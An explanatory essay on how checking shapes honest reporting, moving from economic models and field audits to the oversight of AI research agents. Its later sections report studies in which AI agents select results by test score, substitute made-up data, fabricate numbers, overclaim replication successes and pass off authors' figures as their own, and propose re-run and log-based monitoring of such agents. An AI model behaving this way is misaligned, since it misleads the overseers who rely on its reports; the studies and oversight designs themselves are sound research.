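Besides reporting honestly or selectively, a sender who expects a check can supply less evidence and leave the receiver to find out the rest, switch to a kind of misconduct that the check doesn't detect, or do better work. Whether checking is worthwhile depends largely on which of these the sender chooses.

### When checking replaces evidence

Economists study the first option with models of *Bayesian persuasion*. The sender designs an experiment, choosing how informative it will be, and commits to publishing the true result, whatever it is. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, add receivers who can check the claim for themselves.

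In their model, a claim is either true or false, and the sender wants receivers to accept it. The sender first chooses a public experiment. More informative experiments cost more, with the cost equal to a constant, κ, times the variance of the receivers' belief after they see the result. Each receiver then decides whether to inspect the claim, at a private cost that differs between receivers. Inspection always reveals the truth. Finally, each receiver accepts or rejects the claim.

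Suppose the claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a receiver loses 1 by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A receiver who doesn't inspect therefore accepts the claim if it is at least 50% likely to be true. The sender earns 1 if everyone accepts, and κ is 2.5. At first, the receivers' inspection costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.83.

The sender's best experiment always gives a promising result if the claim is true, and gives one a quarter of the time if it is false. Promising results therefore occur 40% of the time, and after one, the claim is exactly 50% likely to be true. Any other result proves the claim false. The variance of belief is 0.06, so the experiment costs 0.15.

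After a promising result, a receiver who doesn't inspect is wrong half the time, so inspection is worth 0.5. Inspection costs less than that for 60% of receivers, so they inspect and accept only if the claim is true. The other 40% accept without inspecting. On average, 70% accept, and the sender earns 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.13.

If inspection costs fell to between 0 and 0.5 and the sender kept the same experiment, every receiver would inspect after a promising result and accept only true claims. Nobody would make a mistake, but the sender would earn just 0.2 − 0.15, or 0.05. If the sender ran no experiment, inspection would be worth 0.2 to a receiver, so 40% of receivers would inspect, and they would accept if they found the claim true. The sender would then earn 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, without paying for an experiment, so it stops experimenting.

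| | Expensive inspection | Cheap inspection, same experiment | Cheap inspection, sender responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of receivers who inspect | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions | 8% | 0% | 12% |
| Average spending on inspection | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Receivers' total loss | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Sender's payoff | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Receivers inspect more often than before but still make more mistakes, because their own checks don't make up for the evidence they have lost. The sender is also worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that such cases exist whenever the claim starts out less than 50% likely to be true, for some range of costs. They also show that the result holds under small differences in how receivers weigh the two kinds of mistake.

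The result depends on evidence being costly for the sender. If κ were 1 instead of 2.5, the same fall in inspection costs would make the sender's experiment *more* informative. A promising result would leave the claim 58% likely to be true instead of 50%, and the receivers' loss would fall from 0.14 to about 0.08. The sender would bear the extra cost of a more convincing result because it makes receivers less likely to inspect and discover that the claim is false.

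Inspection is also assumed to be perfect, so a receiver who has inspected has no further use for the sender's evidence. This is why the sender gains so little from providing it once everyone inspects. A replication seldom settles a question so completely. If some doubt remained after a check, the sender's evidence would still influence the receivers who had checked, and the sender would probably have more reason to keep providing it.

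Once the sender has stopped experimenting, it benefits from making inspection even easier, because receivers then accept a claim only if they have inspected it and found it true. A sender that encourages people to check its claims may therefore be avoiding the expense of testing them itself.

Lukyanov and Safaryan also ask what happens if receivers share their findings. Suppose each of two receivers would inspect 80% of the time if findings stayed private. If each automatically hears what the other finds, each inspects only 44% of the time, and the chance that a receiver learns the truth falls to 69%. Both are still better off on average because they put less effort into inspection. In a very large audience where each finding has some fixed chance of reaching everybody, the sender again provides no evidence, but almost everyone learns the truth with very little effort. Publishing the results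 of re-runs could therefore protect receivers from a sender who withdraws its own evidence, as long as somebody still does them.

### When checking brings out more evidence

In several similar models, the prospect of a check makes the sender more forthcoming. In *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, Matyskova and Montes (2023) let the receiver gather any amount of extra information at a cost. The sender responds by giving enough information that the receiver doesn't bother to look for more. Cheaper information strengthens the receiver's threat to look, which hurts the sender. Cheaper information never hurts the receiver when there are two possible states and two possible actions, but it can when the receiver has more actions.

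Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification*, change the timing so that the receiver sees the design of the experiment and commits to a probability of checking before the result arrives. In the example above, if experiments were free and nobody checked, the sender could win acceptance 40% of the time. A successful check reduces that to 20%, the share of claims that are true. The sender therefore wants to avoid checks, and the receiver checks less when it expects to make fewer mistakes, so the sender discloses at least as much as it would without checks. It discloses more if avoiding checks is worth more to it than the acceptances it loses by disclosing more.

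Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, gives the example of an online shop that earns a commission on a product priced at 0.6, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If customers can't check quality, the shop recommends everything above 0.2. The recommended products are worth 0.6 on average, so customers buy them but gain nothing on average. If customers can pay 0.01 for a 90% chance of learning a product's quality, the shop recommends only products above 0.34. It also tells customers which ones have quality between 0.50 and 0.92, and they buy those without checking. Customers now gain on average, while the shop's sales fall from 80% of visits to about 52%.

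In all three models, the sender can provide evidence for free. This reasonably describes a laboratory that has made ten runs, reported one, and could release the other nine at almost no cost. The models suggest that a credible threat to check should lead such a laboratory to release more of its existing records. New experiments do cost money, however, and Lukyanov and Safaryan's result suggests that senders may run fewer of them if receivers can easily run their own.

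*Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) studies a sender who, unlike those above, can lie about a result. In any equilibrium where the messages influence the receiver, the sender tells the truth when the facts are favourable enough and otherwise sends the message a sender with good news would send. The receiver checks every favourable message with some probability, including the true ones.

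### Trading one kind of misconduct for another

A check that makes one kind of misconduct riskier can push people towards another. Gall and Maniadis (2017), in *Evaluating Solutions for the Problem of False Positives*, model two researchers competing for one place in a journal. Each can report honestly, report selectively at a personal cost *m*, or fabricate results at a higher cost *s*. These costs include guilt, effort and the risk of punishment. A fabricated result beats a selectively reported one, which beats an honestly reported one, and each researcher wins a tie half the time. Publication is worth *R*.

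For a middle range of costs, researchers mix all three strategies, in these proportions:

share who fabricate = 1 − 2*m*/*R*

share who report selectively = 2*s*/*R* − 1.

The share of researchers who commit each kind of misconduct depends on how risky the other kind is. Fabrication is worthwhile only against a rival who is also cheating, since selective reporting is enough to beat an honest one. If selective reporting becomes riskier, more researchers are honest and fewer have a reason to fabricate. If fabrication becomes riskier, fewer rivals can beat a researcher who reports selectively, so more researchers do so until fabrication is worthwhile again.

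The next table shows how the shares change when *R* is 10.

| Cost of selective reporting | Cost of fabrication | Honest | Selective | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 7 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 9 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3.5 | 9 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gall and Maniadis prove that a strong enough deterrent to selective reporting always reduces total misconduct. Strengthening only the deterrent to fabrication never does if some researchers already report selectively. A heavy penalty for fabrication can eliminate it, but in their example every researcher then reports selectively. That could still be an improvement, because total misconduct counts a forged dataset and an unreported run equally.

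Replication makes both selective reporting and fabrication less rewarding, but it can still backfire. In the last row of the table, it lowers the net payoff from selective reporting by 0.5 and from fabrication by 2, and no honest researchers remain. Compulsory reproduction affects the two even more unequally, because it can expose a made-up result but not a favourable choice of run.

Raising the reward *R* from 10 to 12 in the first row reduces total misconduct from 80% to 67% but increases fabrication from 40% to 50%.

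The model assumes that journal places are fixed in number and that whoever cheats most is certain to win one. If journals had room for every sound paper, honest researchers wouldn't lose out to dishonest ones, and the arms race in cheating would stop. Gall and Maniadis therefore favour reporting rules, which they expect to deter selective reporting. Such rules work only if researchers are reluctant to lie about what they tried. That reluctance is plausible, since leaving a failed run off a signed list is harder to excuse than not mentioning it when no list is required.

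### Bait in the data

A receiver that owns the data can screen for senders who search it for patterns. *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) proposes adding random errors to a dataset before releasing it, then testing any reported finding on the original. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau already add errors to protect people's privacy.

In their model, researchers look for the cause of a yes-or-no outcome among an unlimited number of yes-or-no variables. An informed researcher has a theory that narrows the choice to two variables. One is the true cause and matches the outcome in every record, and the other never matches it. An uninformed researcher searches all the variables for one that matches every record. With so many variables, some will match by chance, so the search always finds a match, but it is almost certainly not the true cause.

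Suppose the data have 100 records, and the owner flips each entry of each variable with 1% probability. A variable that matches perfectly in the released data also matches in the original only if the owner flipped none of its 100 entries, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The other 63.4% of perfect matches are baits, which the owner can prove false. If the owner flips 5% of entries, more than 99% are baits. The flips hardly affect the informed researcher, because confusing the two candidates would take about 100 flips among their 200 entries.

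Uninformed researchers know about the baits but still do best by searching, because they have nothing else to go on. The method therefore screens out their findings without changing their behaviour. The baits test whether a researcher had a reason to expect the result before looking, unlike the planted errors in the previous section, which test whether a checker is working.

Real causes rarely match an outcome perfectly. When an effect is weak, added errors make it harder for honest researchers to detect, so the data's owner would have to weigh that loss against the false findings the errors prevent. The method also becomes less effective if the owner releases the same data again with new errors, because researchers can compare the versions to work out which entries are real. Echenique and He find that the owner should eventually stop adding errors.

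### Two simulations of competing laboratories

A field's methods can change even if people don't respond to incentives. If careless laboratories publish more and train more successors, their habits will spread even if nobody intends to cut corners. Two simulations based on this idea produced apparently opposite results about whether checks can stop the spread.

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each laboratory has an effort level between 1 and 100, and more effort reduces false positives but slows the work. All laboratories start at 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. At the minimum effort the rate is 67%, and a laboratory gets almost nine times as many positive results per round as it would at 75. Only positive results count as new publications. Each round, an old laboratory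 closes, and the most successful of ten drawn at random founds a new one with the same effort level or, occasionally, a slightly different one.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories' effort fell to the minimum when no studies were replicated. They then let replications account for up to half of all studies, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum.

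They explain this with a simpler version that has only careful and careless laboratories. With enough replication, careful laboratories do better on average. But some careless ones escape detection by luck, and these are the most successful. The simulation picks the best of ten laboratories to found each new one, so it selects for luck, just as a sender does by reporting the best of ten runs.

Most of the replications may also have checked laboratories that no longer existed. The simulation draws replication targets at random from up to a million past publications, while a laboratory lasts about 100 rounds. At the starting effort, with half of studies being replications, the laboratories publish about 35 results per round, so a million publications cover more than 25,000 rounds. If every publication is equally likely to be drawn, fewer than one replication in 100 concerns a laboratory that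 still exists. A working laboratory would then be far less likely to be checked than the share of replications suggests.

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, adapted the same simulation but replaced replication with audits of whole laboratories. At regular intervals, auditors examine one previously unaudited laboratory that has published at least 50 papers. In the main version, they are assumed to know the laboratory's true false-positive rate, and they close the laboratory if that rate is above 5% and among the worst third. The audited laboratory then raises its effort by 5, and so do the laboratories that founded it or that it founded.

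Only 0.2% of simulations avoided the collapse in standards without audits, compared with 95% when audits covered 1.94% of papers. Barnett and colleagues used a slightly lower rate, one audit every 75 rounds, when they varied the assumptions.

| Version, with one audit every 75 rounds | Simulations that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| Audited laboratory and its relatives each raise effort by 5 | 71.4% |
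| Same, but auditors close no laboratories | 90.0% |
| Only the relatives raise effort | 42.6% |
| Only the audited laboratory raises effort | 5.3% |
| Nobody raises effort | 0.4% |
| Audited laboratory and its relatives each raise effort by 1 | 100% |
| Audited laboratory and its relatives each raise effort by 10 | 9.3% |

Almost all of the benefit of audits in Barnett and colleagues' simulation comes from the assumption that laboratories improve after an audit. If none improve, closing a third of the audited laboratories achieves almost nothing, which agrees with Smaldino and McElreath's result. Audits also fail if they cause large improvements, because a laboratory that becomes much more careful publishes less and founds fewer successors. The two simulations differ mainly in what they assume about how people respond to checks. Barnett and colleagues assume that laboratories always improve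 after an audit, while Smaldino and McElreath assume that laboratories never change their methods because of a penalty.

Examining many papers from each laboratory also helped. When auditors included laboratories with only 25 papers, the share of simulations that avoided collapse fell from 71.4% to 39.5%, because they closed some good laboratories by chance. A receiver gains the same advantage by averaging the gap over several of a sender's reports.

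In a more realistic version, auditors could see only mistakes, which appeared in a quarter of the papers with false positives. With one audit every 200 rounds and smaller improvements in effort, false positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. The paper's abstract gives these figures just after the 1.94% audit rate, but they come from this separate version. Results varied widely, and only 52.8% of simulations avoided collapse.

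In the simulations, audits preserved good standards but could not restore them. When laboratories started with an effort of 50 or 10 instead of 75, every simulation ended in collapse. Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million a year, but warn that a field with poor standards might need far more audits. They suggest first testing audits in five to ten laboratories to see how people react.

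### Audits of polluters and road builders

Field experiments outside science have measured how people respond to checks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to report what the plant wants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 plants.

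The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned unannounced to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers also repeated measurements at plants in the comparison group to see how honestly auditors reported under the usual system.

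Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeated measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded as well, cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

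The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the repeated measurements alone. They would probably have had less effect if the plants had still chosen their auditors, because an honest auditor would have risked losing customers.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of announcing audits. More than 600 Indonesian villages were about to build roads with public money, and each normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that they would be audited for certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public village meeting.

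To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road should have cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to find out how much material the builders had used, and surveys supplied local prices and wages. He counted the difference between this estimate and the village's accounts as missing money. It averaged about 28% of spending in villages without the announcement and about 19% in villages with it.

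Most of the losses continued even when an audit was certain. Under the deterrence condition, this can happen if auditors miss much of the theft or the penalties are too light. Some officials also switched to a form of corruption that was harder to detect. In villages that expected an audit, project leaders' relatives were more likely to get paid work on the road. This resembles the substitution in Gall and Maniadis's model, although here the total loss still fell.

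Both experiments support the assumption that people behave better when they expect a check, at least while the checking lasts. They are weaker evidence about selective reporting, which is harder to detect than a false pollution reading.

### What journals' checks have changed

Xu and Yang's re-runs of political science papers showed that journals' rules have changed what authors share, but it is much less clear that the rules changed which results authors choose to report.

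*P-Hacking, Data Type and Data-Sharing Policy* (Brodeur, Cook and Neisser, 2024) examined 38,876 test results from 1,106 articles in leading economics journals for an excess of barely significant results, a sign of selective reporting. The journals' data-sharing rules led more authors to provide data but did not reduce this excess. The excess was also no smaller among authors who voluntarily put their data on their own websites.

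The deterrence condition predicts this, since sharing the files adds little risk for a selective author unless someone also tries other analyses. The articles date from 2002 to 2020, and the American Economic Association's data editor started work only near the end of that period, so the study provides little evidence about compulsory checks before publication. Those checks would give authors a stronger reason to correct errors and document their code, but no new reason to report the analyses that failed.

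Detailed analysis plans seem to reduce selective reporting more than registration alone. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. Trials that were only registered in advance looked no different from the rest, but those with a full analysis plan showed significantly less sign of selection. Careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. But a full plan lets readers check the finished paper against it, and an author who knows this has a reason to report the planned analysis even when another one looks better.

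## Checking research done by an AI system

AI agents can now plan experiments, run them and write up the results, usually on computers owned by whoever relies on the work. An agent can make hundreds of runs without paying for them, so it has many more results to choose from than a person would. But its overseer (the receiver, when the sender is an AI agent) can record every run and repeat an experiment with little effort.

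### Selection by test score

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a research task into a finished paper. They invented a task that the underlying language models couldn't have seen in training, in which a program learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

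Machine-learning researchers normally fit models on a training set, choose between them on a validation set, and use a test set once, at the end, to measure the chosen model's performance. Both systems run several experiments and have a language model choose which to pursue or report, and that model can see the test scores. To find out whether the test scores affected its choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. The table shows the results of 200 choices in each condition.

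| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times, so the difference shows that both systems select on the test set. It doesn't show how much this inflates their reported scores. With 10,000 test examples, as here, the inflation may be small. If five models are all truly 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.5 points too high on average, compared with about 5 points with 100 test examples.

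The systems also made choices that their papers didn't always mention. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of at least 97% in four of 20 runs. In those runs, it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with made-up data, rather than looking at the test answers. The same system also tended to choose easy tests when its instructions listed the best previous score on each of 20 datasets. With those scores listed, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% without them.

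Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked the more flattering of two equally valid measures, though the choice sometimes depended on which measure the instructions listed first. The language models in these systems are now well out of date, so the rates may be too. But a better model won't remove a flaw caused by showing test scores to the selection step.

### Conclusions that follow the instructions

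An agent's instructions can also bias its results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. They gave each agent one of five "personas". Agents with the most sceptical persona were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and those with the most eager persona were encouraged to search for an analysis that supported it.

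The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference, so most of this gap came from telling the agent to look for support. Changing the language model also shifted the conclusions, by a large amount on two of the datasets.

An AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected those with serious faults, including 21% of the analyses by the most sceptical persona and 57% of those by the most eager. This narrowed the difference in conclusions but didn't remove it, because many of the one-sided analyses were individually defensible. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code. An overseer who has the prompt can remove any encouragement from it, run the analysis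 many times with several models, and see where the reported result falls among the new ones.

Two analyses can also appear to conflict more than they do. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in US health data and another to find none. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association, but its 95% confidence interval, in the same units, ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. The second analysis was less precise, and because its interval includes the first agent's estimate, it is not evidence against the link.

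### Numbers the experiment did not produce

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, looked for fabricated results rather than selective reporting of real ones. They had a coding agent check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers. The agent compared each claim with the paper's code and stored results, and ran the code if the comparison was inconclusive. It verified 50.0% of the claims, couldn't check 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

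Chen and colleagues use "fabricated" for any mismatch between what a paper reports and what its code does, which is a strong word for the honest bugs this includes. Of the 1,479 claims in this class, about 520 came from code that used typed-in or simulated values in place of part of the experiment. About 280 came from wrongly programmed formulas, which could easily be mistakes.

Papers by people have similar mismatches. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with their code (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). The system reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, and researchers who examined 120 of the discrepancies judged only 1.7% incorrect. The two studies count different things, so they don't show whether AI agents are worse than people at matching papers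 to code.

The rates varied greatly between sources. At a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as lead authors, 53.6% of the claims in rejected papers and 11.7% of those in accepted papers were fabricated by this definition. The checker couldn't verify or refute another 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers. For the newest system, FARS, from 2026, 0.4% of claims were fabricated and 97.9% were verified. This is encouraging, but it covers only one system and 30 papers.

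The overall rate of 21.2% may well be too low. Chen and colleagues tried two coding agents on the same 30 papers and asked experts to judge each agent's flags. The experts confirmed 142 of 144 flags from Claude Code and 270 of 337 from Codex. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised few false alarms. But unless Codex divided the papers into more claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 of the mismatches that Codex found.

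Fabrication and selection need different re-runs because fresh seeds can miss an invented result. One paper in the study reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its code measured nothing and added random noise to a preset rate of 85%. If a receiver ran that code with four fresh seeds, the gap between the reported and re-run rates would average about zero, and the report would probably pass.

Someone has to read the code to catch this, and reading the stored results also helps. For 206 claims, the experiment was as described but the reported value was wrong. About 177 of these claims contradicted the agent's own logs or saved files, and the checker found only about 21 by running the code again.

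### How well AI agents repeat experiments

Machine-learning experiments are often harder to repeat than the published data analyses that AI systems re-ran in earlier sections, because the checker may have to install unfamiliar software and train a model. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested four AI agents on 100 NeurIPS papers. They chose one result from each paper in advance and set a computing budget and how closely the agent had to match the result. A separate language model then judged each attempt from its logs and outputs.

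The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released their code, data and trained model. The best rate fell to 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% where it also had to write the code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so running out of time wasn't the main problem. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers.

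The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best current agents would probably do better. At these rates, though, a failed re-run is only weak evidence that a result is unsound. Suppose 90% of results are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. A failure then lowers the probability that a result is sound from 90% to 85%, while a success raises it to 99%.

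The agents were also bad at judging their own work. They claimed 128 successes, but the judge found only 73. One agent claimed 43 when the judge found 10, while another claimed 19 when the judge found 27. In nine attempts, the agent presented a number from the authors' files as its own measurement. Another 76 attempts followed the method faithfully but gave results outside the tolerance, and Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the agent, the random seed or the hardware.

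An overseer who re-runs their own agent's work avoids much of this trouble, because they already have the code, the data and a computer that ran the experiment.

Training can make an agent better at this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, an agent has an hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate one figure without seeing the original. If the full experiment doesn't fit within those limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

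They used 242 of these tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5 Codex. On the other 68 tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone. Falck and colleagues also report that Faraday was less prone to typing in results and to taking shortcuts that made its work look better.

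Faraday's training may have a drawback for anyone who wants a neutral checker. An AI judge scored each attempt on five criteria, including how closely the new figure matched the original and how well the attempt supported the paper's claim. If the original result was due to chance, an honest re-run would lose marks on both. Most claims in well-known papers are probably sound, so this would rarely matter in training, but the scoring could still teach an agent to expect confirmation. An overseer could correct for this by including papers with results known to be false and rewarding the agent for contradicting them.

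### When AI checkers disagree

The largest test so far of using AI to re-run research took place in July and August 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face and the research website alphaXiv invited the public to reproduce the results of papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Participants used their own coding agents and published a log of each attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers in 19 days.

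An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. The agents found errors, including a flawed theorem and a mismatch between a paper's theory and its code. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about one in nine.

The organisers offered prizes for the best reproductions and, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a separate prize for the best falsification. Participants could therefore win with either outcome, whereas some journals accept only replications that overturn a result. The organisers also re-verified every claimed falsification, as Salunkhe and colleagues note, and found that some were wrong. Re-verification makes sense because a claimed falsification is an accusation against the original researchers,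 and an AI agent can fail to repeat a result for many reasons unrelated to the original work.

### Checkers that share the sender's errors

A second check adds less when the same model does both. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. But if half of the errors each one misses are of a kind that neither can detect, about 11% will get past both, and adding more copies of the model can't bring that below 10%.

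Several of the studies above have the weakness that a model judged work it had helped produce. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor, although it was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own analyses and between 26% and 48% of those by the other models. It may have done better work, or it may have approved of choices it would have made itself. GPT-5.5 judged the work of Faraday, which had used GPT-5.5 to write its code. However, Falck and colleagues compared the judge with 117 rankings by human experts, who generally agreed with it when it preferred Faraday.

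An overseer can reduce the overlap by using a model from a different developer, as Fujimura did, and by having the checker write its own code without seeing the sender's. Neither guarantees independence, because different models learn from much of the same text. To help measure the remaining overlap, the overseer can plant mistakes that the sender's model made in the past and count how many the checker misses.

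### When machines disagree

Even identical code can give different numbers on different machines, because computers round and the order of the steps can therefore change the result. In the arithmetic that many AI models use, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Starting from 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million therefore gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and may add the pieces in a different order each time.

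*TAO* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decide whether a difference is small enough to be rounding. It is meant for customers who pay a provider to run a particular AI model and suspect that the provider ran something cheaper. Someone runs the model on 50 inputs using four types of graphics processor, and records how much the results of each operation vary between processors. The tolerance for each operation is three times its largest recorded variation.

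If the provider's answer differs from the customer's by more than the tolerance, the two parties split the calculation into parts and find the first part where they disagree by too much. They repeat this on that part until a single operation remains. If they halve the calculation each time, this takes 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger does about 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computing as it takes to run the model once. A small committee can then repeat the last operation and vote.

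In tests, 1,000 honest runs produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Yao and colleagues also tried to change a model's answer by altering its calculations without exceeding any tolerance, and never succeeded. A mathematical limit on rounding error was a weaker safeguard, allowing up to 2.4% of such attacks to succeed on one language model, because it has to allow for the worst case.

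These tests covered single passes through trained models. Training a model repeats such calculations thousands of times, and tiny differences can grow. For an experiment that involves training, an overseer can likewise set a tolerance for the final score by running one configuration with one seed on several machines and using the spread of the scores.

### Reading the logs

A complete log shows selective reporting directly, because it includes the runs that the paper left out. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 AI research projects, half of them with the fault, and asked a language model which ones had it. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

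For selection by test score, the logs and code raised the detection probability from 32% to 67% and barely changed the false-alarm probability (25% before, 27% after). The four-run test has a lower detection probability, 35%, but a false-alarm probability of only 5%. If one report in ten is selective, a report flagged from its logs has a 22% chance of being selective, and one flagged by the four-run test has a 44% chance. If both methods flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 66%. A current model would probably read the logs better than the 2025 model in this test.

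The test also assumed truthful logs. Luo and colleagues had to plant some of the faults themselves, and they edited the logs to match, so the results don't show how well a checker would do against an agent that hid its failures. An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on a log that the agent writes. The computers can keep a separate record of every job, and a simple program can count how many times the agent ran each experiment.

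Re-runs remain useful even when experiments are logged, because a log covers only the machines that keep it. An agent might have tried its ideas on other machines, or split one experiment into ten that look like different experiments in the log. A score inflated by picking the best of many attempts will still tend to fall when the overseer runs the experiment again.

Most developers of research agents don't release the random seeds or run records that outside checkers need to repeat a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 systems had public code, but only 38% had released these seeds or records.

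### A monthly plan

Suppose an AI agent reports 200 results a month to its overseer, each for a training change measured as in the running example. At the end of the month, the overseer picks ten results at random and reruns each experiment four times with fresh seeds. These 40 runs take a fifth as much computing as the agent used, if it ran each experiment once.

The overseer can check the ten gaps separately and flag any above 1.84 points, or average them and flag the agent if the average is above 0.58 points. The first rule has a 5% chance of a false alarm per report, and the second has a 5% chance per month.

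| The agent's behaviour | Average gap flags the agent | At least one report flagged | At least one selective report flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 40% | none to flag |
| Best of ten in one report in ten | 13% | 57% | 30% |
| Best of ten in every report | over 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

An agent that always reports selectively is almost certain to be caught in the first month. Occasional selective reporting is much harder to detect, because the ten reports checked each month include only one selective report on average, and the test flags it about a third of the time. The overseer therefore flags a selective report in only 30% of months. An honest agent is flagged at least once in 40% of months (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so an overseer that punished the agent at the first flag each month would punish an honest one about five times a year.

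A flag should therefore lead to a larger re-run before any penalty. The overseer should draw ten more of the agent's reports at random, re-run them, and penalize the agent only if their average gap is above 0.58. More runs of the flagged experiment wouldn't show whether the original result came from selection or luck. For an honest agent, the second check adds 16 runs per month on average and leads to a penalty in 2% of months (40% × 5%). An agent that always selects is still caught 99% of the time. The flagged report should stay out of the second average, since the overseer picked it for its large gap.

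The second stage protects honest agents, but it does little to catch an agent that selects results in a tenth of its reports. Such an agent would face a penalty in only about 7% of months. Pooling a full year of checks would detect it 45% of the time. Pooling three years would raise that to 82%, but few overseers will use the same model for that long.

However, many teams may be using copies of one model at once, and 36 teams could gather three years' worth of checks in a month. The teams would need to give their copies similar instructions, since Bertran and colleagues found that instructions can change the conclusions. They would also need closely matched equipment. With a year's worth of checks, the threshold for the average gap is only 0.17 points, so if scores were 0.17 points lower on the overseers' machines than on the agents', the plan would flag honest agents half the time.

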